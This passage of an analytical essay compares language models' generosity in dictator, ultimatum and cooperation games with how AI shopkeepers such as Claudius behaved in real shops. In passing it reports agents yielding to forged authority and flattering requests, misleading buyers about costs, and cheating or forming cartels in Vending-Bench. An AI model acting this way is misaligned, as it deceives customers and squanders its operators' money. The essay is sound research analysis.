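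The Claude models' cooperation depended on what their opponent had done. Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 92% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but only 4% of the time after its opponent had defected. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 89% and 9%. Sonnet 3.7 was similarly good to partners who treated it well, but punished those who didn't.

### Turning gifts and rejections into two numbers

Economists often summarise such choices with a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. It assumes that people care about their own money but dislike unequal outcomes, and that being behind may bother them more or less than being ahead. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, the player's utility is

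U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

α is the weight a player puts on having less than the other player, which economists sometimes call envy, and β is the weight on having more, or guilt. Both are zero for a purely selfish player.

The dictator game reveals something about β. When a dictator who is ahead gives away $1, it has $1 less, but the gap between the players shrinks by $2. Giving is therefore worthwhile if

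2β > 1

or in other words if β is more than 1/2. Suppose that a dictator has $10 and a β of 0.6. If it keeps everything, its utility is 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4. If it splits the money equally, its utility is 5, so it shares. With a β of 0.4, keeping everything is worth 6, so it gives nothing.

Rejections reveal α. A responder who accepts a share s of the pot, where s is less than half, is behind by 1 − 2s. Rejecting gives both players nothing, for a utility of zero. The responder therefore accepts if

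s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0

which is the same as s ≥ α / (1 + 2α). A threshold t can be turned back into α with

α = t / (1 − 2t)

Sonnet 3.7's threshold of 20.1% gives an α of about 0.34. With a $10 pot, an offer of $1.50 would then be worth 1.50 − 0.34 × 7 = −$0.88 to it, so it would reject the offer. An offer of $2.50 would be worth 2.50 − 0.34 × 5 = $0.80, so it would accept.

### Where the two numbers fall short

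Sonnet 3.7's average gift of 41% is a problem for this model, which predicts that a dictator gives either nothing or half. (At a β of exactly 1/2, any gift up to half is equally good.) Giving half in 82 trials and nothing in 18 would produce that average, but with a standard deviation of about 19 points. The actual standard deviation was only 9.6 points, so Sonnet 3.7 must often have given something in between.

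One way to allow for such gifts is to make large gaps disproportionately unpleasant. If the penalty for being ahead is a weight b times the square of the gap, a dictator dividing a pot of 1 has a utility of

(1 − s) − b(1 − 2s)²

and the best gift is s = 1/2 − 1/(8b). A gift of 41% then implies a b of about 1.4, and the 32.1% that Sonnet 3.7 gave with extended thinking implies about 0.7. On this version, extended thinking halved the weight that the model put on being ahead. But this is a description of its answers, and a different penalty curve would give a different ratio.

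People typically dislike being behind more than being ahead, so their α is larger than their β. Under the simple version, several language models seem to have a larger β than α. GPT-4o split the points equally in 99% of Li and Shirado's dictator trials, which requires a β of at least 1/2, but the lowest offer it would accept averaged only 10%, which implies an α of roughly 0.13. Sonnet 3.7's α of 0.34 also looks low for a model that gave so much.

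*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same reversal for Google's open model Gemma, with an α of about 0.45 and a β of about 0.54. This α is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that Gemma accepted any positive offer. In the standard formula, a responder with an α of 0.45 rejects every offer below 24%. Accepting any positive offer implies an α close to zero, which would make the reversal larger.

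In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to the dictator choices of open-weight models, with an added term for random variation. For eight of the nine models they could fit, the weight on being ahead was between about 1.5 and 3.7. (They use α for this weight and β for the other.) Taken literally, a weight above 1 means that a player would destroy a dollar of its own to be a dollar less ahead. It is more likely that these models reliably split the pot in half and that the data can't determine the weight precisely, since any value above 1/2 predicts the same split.

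The tenth model, Gemma 3, always gave nothing in the basic version of the game, so Cook and colleagues couldn't estimate its weights. This doesn't fit well with the other study's finding that Gemma was prone to guilt, though the two studies may have used different versions of the model.

Gifts of more than half are harder to explain. They cost the giver money and leave the giver with less than the recipient, so no dictator with positive weights would choose them. But Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, found that small models from the Grok, Gemini and Llama families often gave away most of the pot.

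In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), Araujo and Uhlig studied the ultimatum game with pots of $10 to $10,000. BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, reports in its 2026 summary of the same title that some models in some conditions offered considerably more than half. BFI suggests this is because training for helpfulness and politeness has gone too far. In a later abstract, Araujo and Uhlig instead attribute these offers to the risk of rejection.

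A proposer that fears rejection may be trying to make money but be badly wrong about responders, since people rarely turn down half. Teaching it how people respond would lower its offers, but not those of a proposer that simply wanted the other player to have more.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) allows for this kind of problem by using separate parameters for what a model prefers and for how it turns those preferences into choices. This is sensible, because fitting only α and β would count every misunderstanding as a preference.

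### The same question with more money

An average gift is a useful forecast only if it stays roughly the same when unimportant details change. Polachek and colleagues changed the size of the pot, and the dictators' average gifts moved a great deal:

| Pot in rupees | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.0% | 45.7% | 34.4% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 50.0% | 38.5% | 22.7% | 10.1% |
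| 2,000 | 20.0% | 12.7% | 24.8% | 1.4% |
| 20,000 | 35.0% | 26.7% | 13.1% | 0.5% |
| 200,000 | 50.0% | 46.8% | 16.8% | 0.0% |

People tend to give a smaller share when more money is at stake, and Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly followed this pattern. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the smallest share at 2,000 rupees and about half at the smallest and largest stakes. It is hard to think of a preference that would produce this. A model may treat splitting 2,000 rupees as a different kind of problem from splitting 200, for reasons that have little to do with money.

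For each of four pot sizes, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in all 300 trials. At the fifth, 20,000 rupees, the average and standard error match an even split between answers of 50% and 20%. The model already owned 493 rupees in exactly half of those trials, which may have determined its answer.

Almost all the variation is between prompts, so running the same prompt again adds very little information. Treating the five pot sizes as a sample of five gives a standard error of about six percentage points for Sonnet 4.5's average gift, and a sixth size could easily have produced a gift of 20% or 50%. Treating all 1,500 answers as independent would give a misleadingly small standard error of about a third of a point. Asking 100 different questions once each would reveal more about the model than asking the same question 100 times.

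The other studies also differ on the effect of larger stakes. BFI reports that models in Araujo and Uhlig's experiments generally kept more for themselves when the pot was larger, but Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash became more generous.

### Small changes in wording

Polachek and colleagues used two ultimatum game prompts, and both began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. One prompt repeated this request at the end, which added no information about the game. With the repetition, Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 trials, regardless of the size of the pot or what it already owned. Without it, Sonnet offered 37% on average. The repetition raised Opus 4.5's offers by about 21 percentage points.

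DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave 27.6% as a dictator in Li and Shirado's neutral wording, but almost always gave nothing in Polachek and colleagues' version, which included advice to give as little as possible. GPT-4o's giving fell only from 49.6% to about 46%. The advice may therefore have had a large effect on one model and hardly any on the other, and a single neutral test wouldn't have shown which model it would affect more.

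Einwiller and colleagues tested wording more systematically. They wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game, asked each one ten times, and varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit. Most models usually split the pot in half, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small and by then fairly old model, almost always did. Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic and gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin".

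The researchers' system prompts included real ones from commercial chatbots. Short prompts, such as one telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, made little difference. The long prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous, including those from Google and OpenAI, and Grok's prompt did the same for most of them. Claude's prompt had no significant effect. None of these prompts told a model to make a profit, so the results don't show how generous a model would be if it were told to run a shop for profit.

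### Playing for oneself and advising someone else

Cook and colleagues described the dictator game in three ways. In the first, the model itself divided the pot. In the second, they described two players and asked the model to play Player A, who divides the pot. In the third, they asked it to advise Player A.

Mistral Small 3.2, a French open-weight model, recommended giving about 6% when it was the adviser but gave about 51% when it played as Player A. Llama 4 Scout, from Meta, recommended about 1% and gave about 45%. Other models, including OLMo 2, changed little between the two roles.

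One explanation is that an adviser's job is to look after somebody else's interests, so a helpful model recommends keeping the money. A model that plays for itself has no use for the money, so it loses nothing by splitting it equally. Business agents also act for someone else, so a standard dictator test may overstate how much of its employer's money a model would give away. But Cook and colleagues tested only open models, and nobody has shown that Claude makes the same distinction.

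According to BFI, the models in Araujo and Uhlig's experiments typically made more generous offers to humans than to other language models. Their offers to humans also exceeded the minimum needed for acceptance by a wider margin. This may be because the models were trained on conversations with people, who like to be treated well.

In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots, including Claude and two versions of Gemini. Their offers varied much less than those in the earlier study, with all five offering between 30% and 47% and none making extreme offers. Consumer chatbots come with standing instructions from their makers, which could have made their offers more consistent. Another possible explanation is that the models are newer. Either way, a Claude model running on a developer's own prompt may not play like the Claude app.

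### Reasoning before giving

Extended thinking cut Sonnet 3.7's dictator gift by about nine percentage points. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, cut its gift from 50% to 10%. In Li and Shirado's other comparisons, the reasoning models also gave less. OpenAI's o1 gave 42% and GPT-4o gave 50%, while a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 30% and the ordinary version gave 47%. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the Sonnet and Qwen results, because the models in each pair may differ in more than their reasoning.

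In a further test, Li and Shirado had a single model, GPT-4o, decide whether to contribute to a group project. The project would double all contributions and share them equally among four players. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered at once, but in only 33% when it first had to write out fifteen steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut contributions by more than half.

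Claude Sonnet 3.7 still contributed to the group project in 93 of 100 trials with extended thinking, compared with 99 without it. Reasoning seems to make models less giving in general, but the size of the effect in one model is a poor guide to its size in another. Its effect on rejections was inconsistent, lowering the smallest offer Qwen would accept but raising the smallest Claude would accept.

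### Recognising a textbook game

Economists first gave these games to language models partly to see whether the models could stand in for human subjects. Horton suggested this use in 2023 and showed that models chose differently when he assigned them different preferences. The same year, Brookins and DeBacker found that ChatGPT tended to choose fair divisions. In 2024, Mei and colleagues compared chatbots' behaviour with people's as a kind of Turing test.

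Horton's more recent work aims to build agents that match people more closely. *General Social Agents* (2025) replays six classic dictator decisions with agents whose weights on self-interest, efficiency and inequality the researchers adjusted to fit human choices. A developer predicting how a model will run a shop needs to know what the model does without such adjustments. Many newer models also reason at length, and their reasoning often shows familiarity with the experiment.

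In one 20-rupee ultimatum game that Polachek and colleagues published, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stated that people often reject offers below 20% and that typical proposers offer 30% to 40%. It also noted that the instructions were nudging it towards 1 rupee. The model went back and forth between 1, 5, 8 and 10, apparently trying to guess the expected answer, and settled on 5.

Knowledge of the research can also lead a model to reason about the wrong game. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, Microsoft's Phi 4 justified a gift of 40% by noting that players commonly accept offers of around 40% to 50%. But if the other player refused the gift in this game, the dictator kept the whole pot. Phi 4 had apparently confused this with the ultimatum game. Its gift looked like kindness in the data, but its stated reasons included avoiding rejection.

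Cook and colleagues tried to prevent this by disguising the game, for instance as a currency exchange. The models then kept more for themselves. They may therefore have been fair in the ordinary version partly because they recognised a situation in which people expect fairness. Or the disguise may have made it unclear that there was another person to be fair to. A disguised game that still clearly described the recipient would help to separate these explanations.

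### A new version may play differently

Models that play alike in one kind of game evidently don't always play alike in another, so results from a model's relatives can't reliably fill the gaps in the first table. In Affonso's cooperation games, the Claude models Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all cooperated 69% to 72% of the time. But in the rupee dictator game, Sonnet 4.5 gave 41% and Opus 4.5 gave 3%.

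Other companies' models changed more. Affonso found that cooperation rose from 23% in GPT-5.3 to 48% in GPT-5.4, and fell from 56% in Gemini 3 Pro to 36% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are rough because each model played each fixed opponent only once per game, but the change between the two GPT models is too large to be due to chance.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) found a change in the opposite direction between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. In its game, each player in turn either passes or takes, and taking ends the game. In one version, GPT-5.1 always passed, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took from the third decision onwards. The study suggests that OpenAI may have been correcting for sycophancy. If so, the correction also made the model less cooperative in a game about money.

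GPT-5.5 could therefore be considerably more or less generous than GPT-5, and the same is true of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models before and after Sonnet 4 both gave about 41%, but they had different instructions, so Sonnet 4 would not necessarily give the same amount. Running all six shop models through the same set of differently worded games would take an afternoon and cost far less than running a shop.

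## Whether the shop behaviour matched the game results

No published study appears to have run the same model in both a bargaining game and a real shop. Any comparison has to combine separate experiments, with different instructions and sometimes different versions of a model, so the conclusions here are inferences. Anthropic's first shopkeeper was generous, as the game results had suggested, but nothing in those results pointed to its worst mistakes. The Stockholm café's two models also seem to have ranked in the opposite order in the games from their order in the café.

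### What the game profiles predict

It is easy to turn a gift in a game into a price in a shop. If a good costs the shop c and is worth v to the customer, a seller that gives away a share g of the surplus charges

p = v − g(v − c)

The bag of nuts costs the shop $1 and is worth $3 to the customer, which leaves $2 to divide. Sonnet 3.7 gave away 41% in the dictator game, so it should charge 3 − 0.41 × 2 = $2.18. If the customer names the price instead, Sonnet 3.7 should accept about $1.40 or more, because its lowest acceptable offer was about 20%. In neither case should it sell the nuts for less than $1.

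The table makes the same comparison for the other shopkeepers. Where possible, it uses the amount the model gave in the dictator game, because ultimatum offers also reflect the risk of rejection. The figures come from Li and Shirado, Polachek and colleagues, and Affonso.

| Model that ran a shop | Game result used | Predicted price of the nuts | What happened in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Its own gift, 41% | $2.18 | Discounts, free items, sales below cost |
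| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | – | Sold $50 of credit for $1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Its own gift, 41% | $2.18 | Few losses in the office, charged nothing at the newspaper |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic models' ultimatum offers, 40–50% | $2.00–$2.20 | High prices, no record of haggling |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro's gift, 22% | $2.56 | Agreed to a 99% discount |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5's gift, 34% | $2.32 | Refused a free item to an influencer |

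Of the models compared, Sonnet 3.7 behaved in the shop most as its game results suggested, at least in direction. The games suggested that as a seller it would leave customers a large part of the surplus, and as Claudius it often left them more than that.

Sonnet 4.5 has the same predicted price, but it mostly avoided losses in Anthropic's offices and ended up charging nothing at the *Wall Street Journal*. No single game profile can fit both results. The customers differed, and some details of the set-up probably did too, but a game profile doesn't account for either.

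Luna's record has no count of concessions, so it can't be used to test the prediction for Sonnet 4.6. The $48 book doesn't fit any game profile.

The café is the only shop run by two models from different companies, and their behaviour there didn't match the game results. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave less than GPT-5 in the dictator game and offered less in the ultimatum game. In Affonso's cooperation games, Gemini 3.1 Pro itself cooperated less than GPT-5.4. All three results suggest that Gemini would be the firmer shopkeeper, but Gemini was the one that agreed to a 99% discount. The evidence is thin, since most of the game results come from related models and each model has only one well-known incident in the café.

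The predictions also range only from $2.00 to $2.56, whereas the real agents charged anything from nothing to nearly twice what a book costs elsewhere.

### The $100 six-pack

When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru that sells for $15, the customer was offering Claudius a surplus of $85, or a little less after delivery. In the ultimatum game, this would be like a proposer offering the responder the entire pot. Going by Sonnet 3.7's threshold of 20%, it should have accepted anything above

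15 + 0.2 × 85 = $32

Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

A dislike of unequal outcomes can't explain why the seller ignored the offer. A seller who felt guilty about taking the whole $85 could have asked for $57.50, so that each side gained $42.50. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, that outcome is worth 42.5 to the seller whatever its weights on envy (α) and guilt (β), because both sides gain the same amount. Ignoring the offer is worth zero, so it is never the best choice.

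Most of the other explanations don't work either. The customer didn't lie about who was in charge, and an agent eager to please would have found the drink. Claudius may not have known what a six-pack cost, and so couldn't see the profit, though it had a search tool and had used it to find Dutch chocolate milk. Most likely, Claudius treated the message as a suggestion about what to stock and never considered it as an offer.

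### Cubes below cost

Anthropic hasn't published the costs and prices of individual tungsten cubes, so suppose that a cube costs the shop $60, a customer would pay up to $80, and Claudius charges $45. The surplus is $20. The customer gains $35, which is more than the whole surplus, and the shop loses $15. With Sonnet 3.7's α of about 0.34, the sale is worth

−15 − 0.34 × (35 + 15) = −32

to the seller. Refusing to sell is worth zero, and selling at $70, which gives each side $10, is worth 10. Guilt doesn't come into it. A seller who charges less than cost is both losing money and behind the customer, and the model counts both against the sale.

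Claudius's price of $45 is easy to explain if it didn't know that the cube had cost $60. It is harder to explain if Claudius was being kind and didn't care about equality. Suppose that it values each dollar the customer gains at w of its own dollars. Cutting the price by $1 then costs it $1 and gives it a benefit worth w dollars. It should therefore charge as much as the customer will pay if w is below 1, and give the cube away if w is above 1. A price of $45 makes sense in neither case.

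This argument assumes that the seller looks only at what each side gains from the sale. A seller that compares what each side owns could have a fairness reason to give something away. If an item costs c and is worth v to a much poorer customer, giving it away narrows the gap by c + v, so it is worthwhile when

β > c / (c + v)

A β of just over 1/4 is enough to justify giving away a $1 bag of crisps that is worth $3 to a hungry person. Fairness could therefore explain the free crisps for the customer who claimed to have lost their food stamps. That argument is harder to make for Anthropic employees who wanted a paperweight from a shop worth $1,000.

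### Why the agents gave so much

Most of the giveaways probably happened because the agents agreed to requests too readily and quoted prices without checking their costs. A preference for fairness may explain the crisps and some of the discount codes that Claudius gave to people who felt left out, but not much else.

The best evidence that Claudius was too agreeable is Anthropic's report that employees convinced it to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. This made nobody richer and no outcome more equal, and it didn't depend on costs. One would expect it if the model tended to do whatever the person it was talking to asked. The 99% discount fits the same pattern.

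Anthropic blames the model's training to be helpful. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) similarly attributes model sellers' poor concessions to training for politeness and cooperation, and adds that such sellers concede when they should be looking for the buyer who will pay most. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't cover why Claudius ignored the customer who pointed out the free Coke Zero.

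Deception about authority mattered in a few spectacular cases, such as the invented compliance rule at the *Wall Street Journal* and the $5 MacBooks. But people got the staff discount and the Happy Hour credit without claiming any special authority. The agents could also be careless about authority even when nobody had forged a document. According to Andon Labs, one agent created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman.

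Lost memory helps explain why Claudius brought back discount codes within days of planning to abolish them. It doesn't explain the sale of $50,000 of credit for $1,000, because the agent had worked out both numbers in the same message. Researchers can test whether forgetting caused a concession by putting the same request to an agent with no history. If that agent also grants it, forgetting isn't the cause.

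The second phase of Project Vend also suggests two causes. Better cost information and compulsory price checks probably made sales below cost less common, but refunds and store credits increased.

### Knowing the cost and still losing money

Showing a model its costs doesn't always stop it from making a loss. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model bargained over a single good. The seller always knew its cost, the buyer always knew its value, and a profitable deal was always possible. When Claude Sonnet 5 knew only its own cost or value, it tried to accept a deal that would have left it worse off in 8.9% of negotiations, which should be 8 of 90 given the design. It never did this when it also knew the other side's cost or value.

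A difference of eight to none is unlikely to be chance. But the model had its own cost or value in its instructions both times, so it wasn't short of the information it needed to avoid a loss. Perhaps seeing both numbers made it more likely to compare the price with each of them. If so, Anthropic's compulsory price check may have helped Claudius partly by making it use a number that it might otherwise have ignored. (The eight cases may include buyers who overpaid as well as sellers who charged too little.)

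Older models failed a simpler version of this test. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba sell cars, houses and electronic devices to one another. They told each seller the wholesale cost and forbade it to sell for less, but some still did.

In one version, the buyer was told not to exceed a budget set 20% below the wholesale cost, so any deal meant that the buyer had overspent or the seller had broken its own rule by selling below cost. GPT-3.5 and a small Qwen model closed more deals than the average seller at every budget, including this one. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which made the most money overall, adapted better to what the buyer could pay.

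Neither experiment included a customer with a sad story or a forged letter. A shop that displays its costs should therefore also use software to block any sale below cost, unless a person has approved it.

### What a shop adds to a game

Li and Shirado told Sonnet 3.7 that it would "earn the remaining points", whereas Claudius handled its employer's money and had been told to make a profit. This difference ought to have made Claudius harder on customers than the games suggest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that models tend to reject low offers in the ultimatum game unless someone tells them to act purely as maximisers.

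Erdogan and colleagues gave their models that kind of instruction, and it probably had a large effect. In the shortest version of their bargaining experiment, one side named a price and the other accepted or rejected it, as in an ultimatum game. When both sides knew the cost and the value, GPT-5.1 kept 97.3% of the surplus as a seller making the offer, but accepted 0.4% as a seller responding to one. GPT-5, a closely related model, had offered the other player 45% when Polachek and colleagues asked it to play as if it were human.

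So the profit instruction makes Claudius's generosity more puzzling, unless something else in the shop worked against it. Conversation is a good candidate. Erdogan and colleagues also let the models exchange up to six messages and scored each deal by how evenly it divided the surplus. If s is the seller's share, the score is

4s(1 − s)

which is 1 for an equal split and 0 when one side takes everything. With full information, deals between copies of Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six. If all the deals in each group had been alike, that would be a change from a 94–6 split to a 64–36 split.

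The extra messages gave neither side any new bargaining power. In both versions, the agent that spoke first could also make the last offer, so two purely selfish agents should have reached the same lopsided deal. Talking seems to have moved Opus 5.5 towards a more even split. It had much less effect on Grok 4.7, whose sellers still took 98.7% in six-message games when they spoke first.

Customers can also lie, which nobody does in a dictator game. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) allowed for this in *Used Car Salesbots?* by having pairs of identical models haggle over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. The models included Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which have also run real shops. The buyer and seller each sent a message and a price simultaneously, for up to six rounds. They traded halfway between the two prices once the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's.

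Suppose that the seller can get $1 for a bag of rice elsewhere and the buyer would pay up to $2. The average results then correspond to these prices:

| What each side knew | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both knew both limits | $1.48 | $1.50 |
| Only the seller knew both | $1.29 | $1.41 |
| Only the buyer knew both | $1.68 | $1.67 |
| Each knew only its own | $1.47 | $1.56 |

The better-informed side got the worse deal, the opposite of what economic theory predicts. A Sonnet 4.6 seller that knew everything kept only 29% of the surplus. It could have worked out that $1.50 was the equal split, so a wish to be fair can't explain why it settled for $1.29. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side made concessions towards an extreme price set by the side that knew less.

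Informed Sonnet 4.6 sellers made misleading claims about their costs and still conceded most of the surplus. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, gave them an average of 1.09 out of 4 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. An agent that gives in easily, like Claudius, therefore isn't necessarily kind or truthful.

GPT-5.5 gave up less than Sonnet 4.6 when it was the informed seller, which agrees with Petersson's impression that GPT-5.5 was hard to manipulate in the café. On this point, haggling seems to predict behaviour in the shop better than the dictator game does. But the experiment didn't include Gemini, so it doesn't show whether haggling would have ranked the café's two models correctly.

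None of these agents met the same customer twice, but Claudius saw the same people for months. A seller can have a selfish reason to be generous to a customer who will come back, so a discount for a regular is weaker evidence of kindness than a gift in a one-off game. Regular customers also had time to learn which arguments worked on Claudius.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro in an auction and a café

A model can bargain hard in one setting and concede easily in another. Erdogan and colleagues also ran simulated auctions, in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without talking. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

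Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café's first model, captured 97% of the possible gains when its agents knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. When they knew the exact numbers, it captured 78%, because sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and profitable trades fell through. At the café in Stockholm, the same model agreed to take 99% off when a customer asked.

Gemini was told to maximise its own gain in the auction, where nobody could ask it for a favour. Its instructions in the café included being friendly and easygoing, and somebody there did ask for one. Gemini may have had the same character in both places and done what each situation seemed to call for. If so, a test without a customer who asks for things will be little help in predicting how a model behaves in a shop full of them.

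GPT-5.5 was more consistent. It quoted real prices and stayed out of cartels in Vending-Bench, and it refused the influencer in the café. The models that cheated most in Vending-Bench, such as Opus 4.6, don't seem to have published results from a real shop.

Training could make a model bargain harder as a shopkeeper. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic suggested that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, might teach a model to make sound business decisions and stop selling metal at a loss. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding it for its share of the surplus as a seller. Its prices rose by 35% to 47% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72 points out of 4. In one version, the average price was higher than the good was worth to the buyer.

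Anthropic may have faced the same trade-off. In his talk, Petersson said that the company's system card for Opus 4.8 described removing a part of training meant to teach business skills. He thought this explained the model's lower earnings in Vending-Bench, and it may also explain why the model behaved better there. Training a model to run a shop only for profit could stop it from giving away tungsten cubes but also lead it to cheat customers.

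### Card dealers in the laboratory and at their stalls

Economists have previously compared how people behave in games and in real trading. List (2006), in *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, studied dealers at a sports-card show. He first had them play sellers in a laboratory game. The buyer chose a price and asked for a certain quality, and the seller then decided what quality to deliver.

In one version, the best card cost the dealer $50 and was worth $80 to the buyer, while the worst cost $4 and was worth $6. A dealer paid $65 would make $61 by sending the worst card but only $15 by sending the best. The dealers knew they wouldn't face the same buyer again in the game, but they still tended to send better cards to buyers who paid more, as students had done in earlier experiments.

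List then sent buyers to dealers' stalls to offer either $20 or $65 for a card of a certain quality. The dealers didn't know this was an experiment, and List had every card professionally graded afterwards. Local dealers, who could expect to see the buyer again, gave better cards to buyers who paid more, but dealers from elsewhere didn't.

The locals might have been kinder, or they might have been protecting their reputations. To find out, List ran the same test with old tickets and ticket stubs. No company graded these until June 2003, so buyers had no independent way to check their quality. Before the main grading company announced its new service that April, buyers who paid more didn't get better tickets from either group. After the announcement, buyers who paid more got better tickets from the locals but not from the others.

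Much of what looked like fairness at the stalls was probably concern about getting caught. The local dealers began selling better tickets as soon as the company announced its professional grading service, before it had published its criteria. This suggests they already knew how to judge a ticket's quality.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, had the same people play several games, observed how they behaved towards others outside the laboratory, and asked about their past behaviour. How people played explained both the observed and the reported behaviour poorly. So if dictator games don't predict how a model runs a shop, models may not be unusual in this.

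List's dealers, though, were more generous in the laboratory than at their stalls, whereas the gap ran the other way for Claudius, which gave away more in the shop than any fair division of the surplus would allow. The dealers had their own money at stake and knew what a card was worth, while Claudius was spending someone else's money and often hadn't looked up the cost. People seem to become more selfish when a game turns into a business, but a language model may give more away simply because more people ask it for things.

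### What the games may still predict

Anthropic's first shopkeeper, Sonnet 3.7, gave discounts too readily, as a developer could have expected from its play in games. In Li and Shirado's experiments, it gave away 41% and cooperated in all 100 of its prisoner's dilemmas.

But the same developer would have worried about nearly every model. All four models that Li and Shirado tested without a reasoning mode gave away more than 40%, so the dictator game hardly separated them. A model's play in one game was also a poor guide to its play in another. DeepSeek-V3 gave away 49% as a dictator but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. Li and Shirado cite earlier research that found people have consistent habits across such games, and that these habits are linked to helpful behaviour in real life. That research gives more reason to trust the games than Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez's result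 does, but DeepSeek-V3's results show that a model may not have such consistent habits.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' preferences changed with how the options were presented, as the rupee games had suggested.

Claude Opus 4.5 comes closest to having been tested both in a game and with real goods. It gave away only 3% as a dictator in the rupee games, and in Project Deal it got higher prices than Haiku 4.5. In one example Anthropic describes, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

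This fits, but there don't seem to be comparable game results for Haiku, and Opus may simply be the more capable negotiator. Participants also rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 and 7 each meant that the deal was unfair to one side. Those ratings don't seem to fit an agent that gives away 3%. However, most of the deals were between two Opus agents, and two equally stingy bargainers would tend to meet in the middle.

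The games may be most useful for predicting how a given model will change when its set-up changes. Sonnet 3.7 became less generous with extended thinking, as did GPT-4o when asked to reconsider its first answer. In the shop, Anthropic got better results when it made Claudius research a price before replying, and Andon Labs found that asking agents to think again about profit could stop a bad promotion. A developer who had seen the game results might well have tried these fixes first.

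Even here the match is imperfect. The price research gave Claudius new information as well as more time to think. And when Claudius and Seymour Cash discussed a customer's request at length, they often talked themselves into making an exception, so more deliberation didn't always make them less generous.

More game results for the existing shopkeepers would be of limited help. With only six models, the correlation between their gifts in games and their concessions in shops would have to be above about 0.81 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The games would have to predict behaviour in the shops very closely, and the café suggests that they don't.
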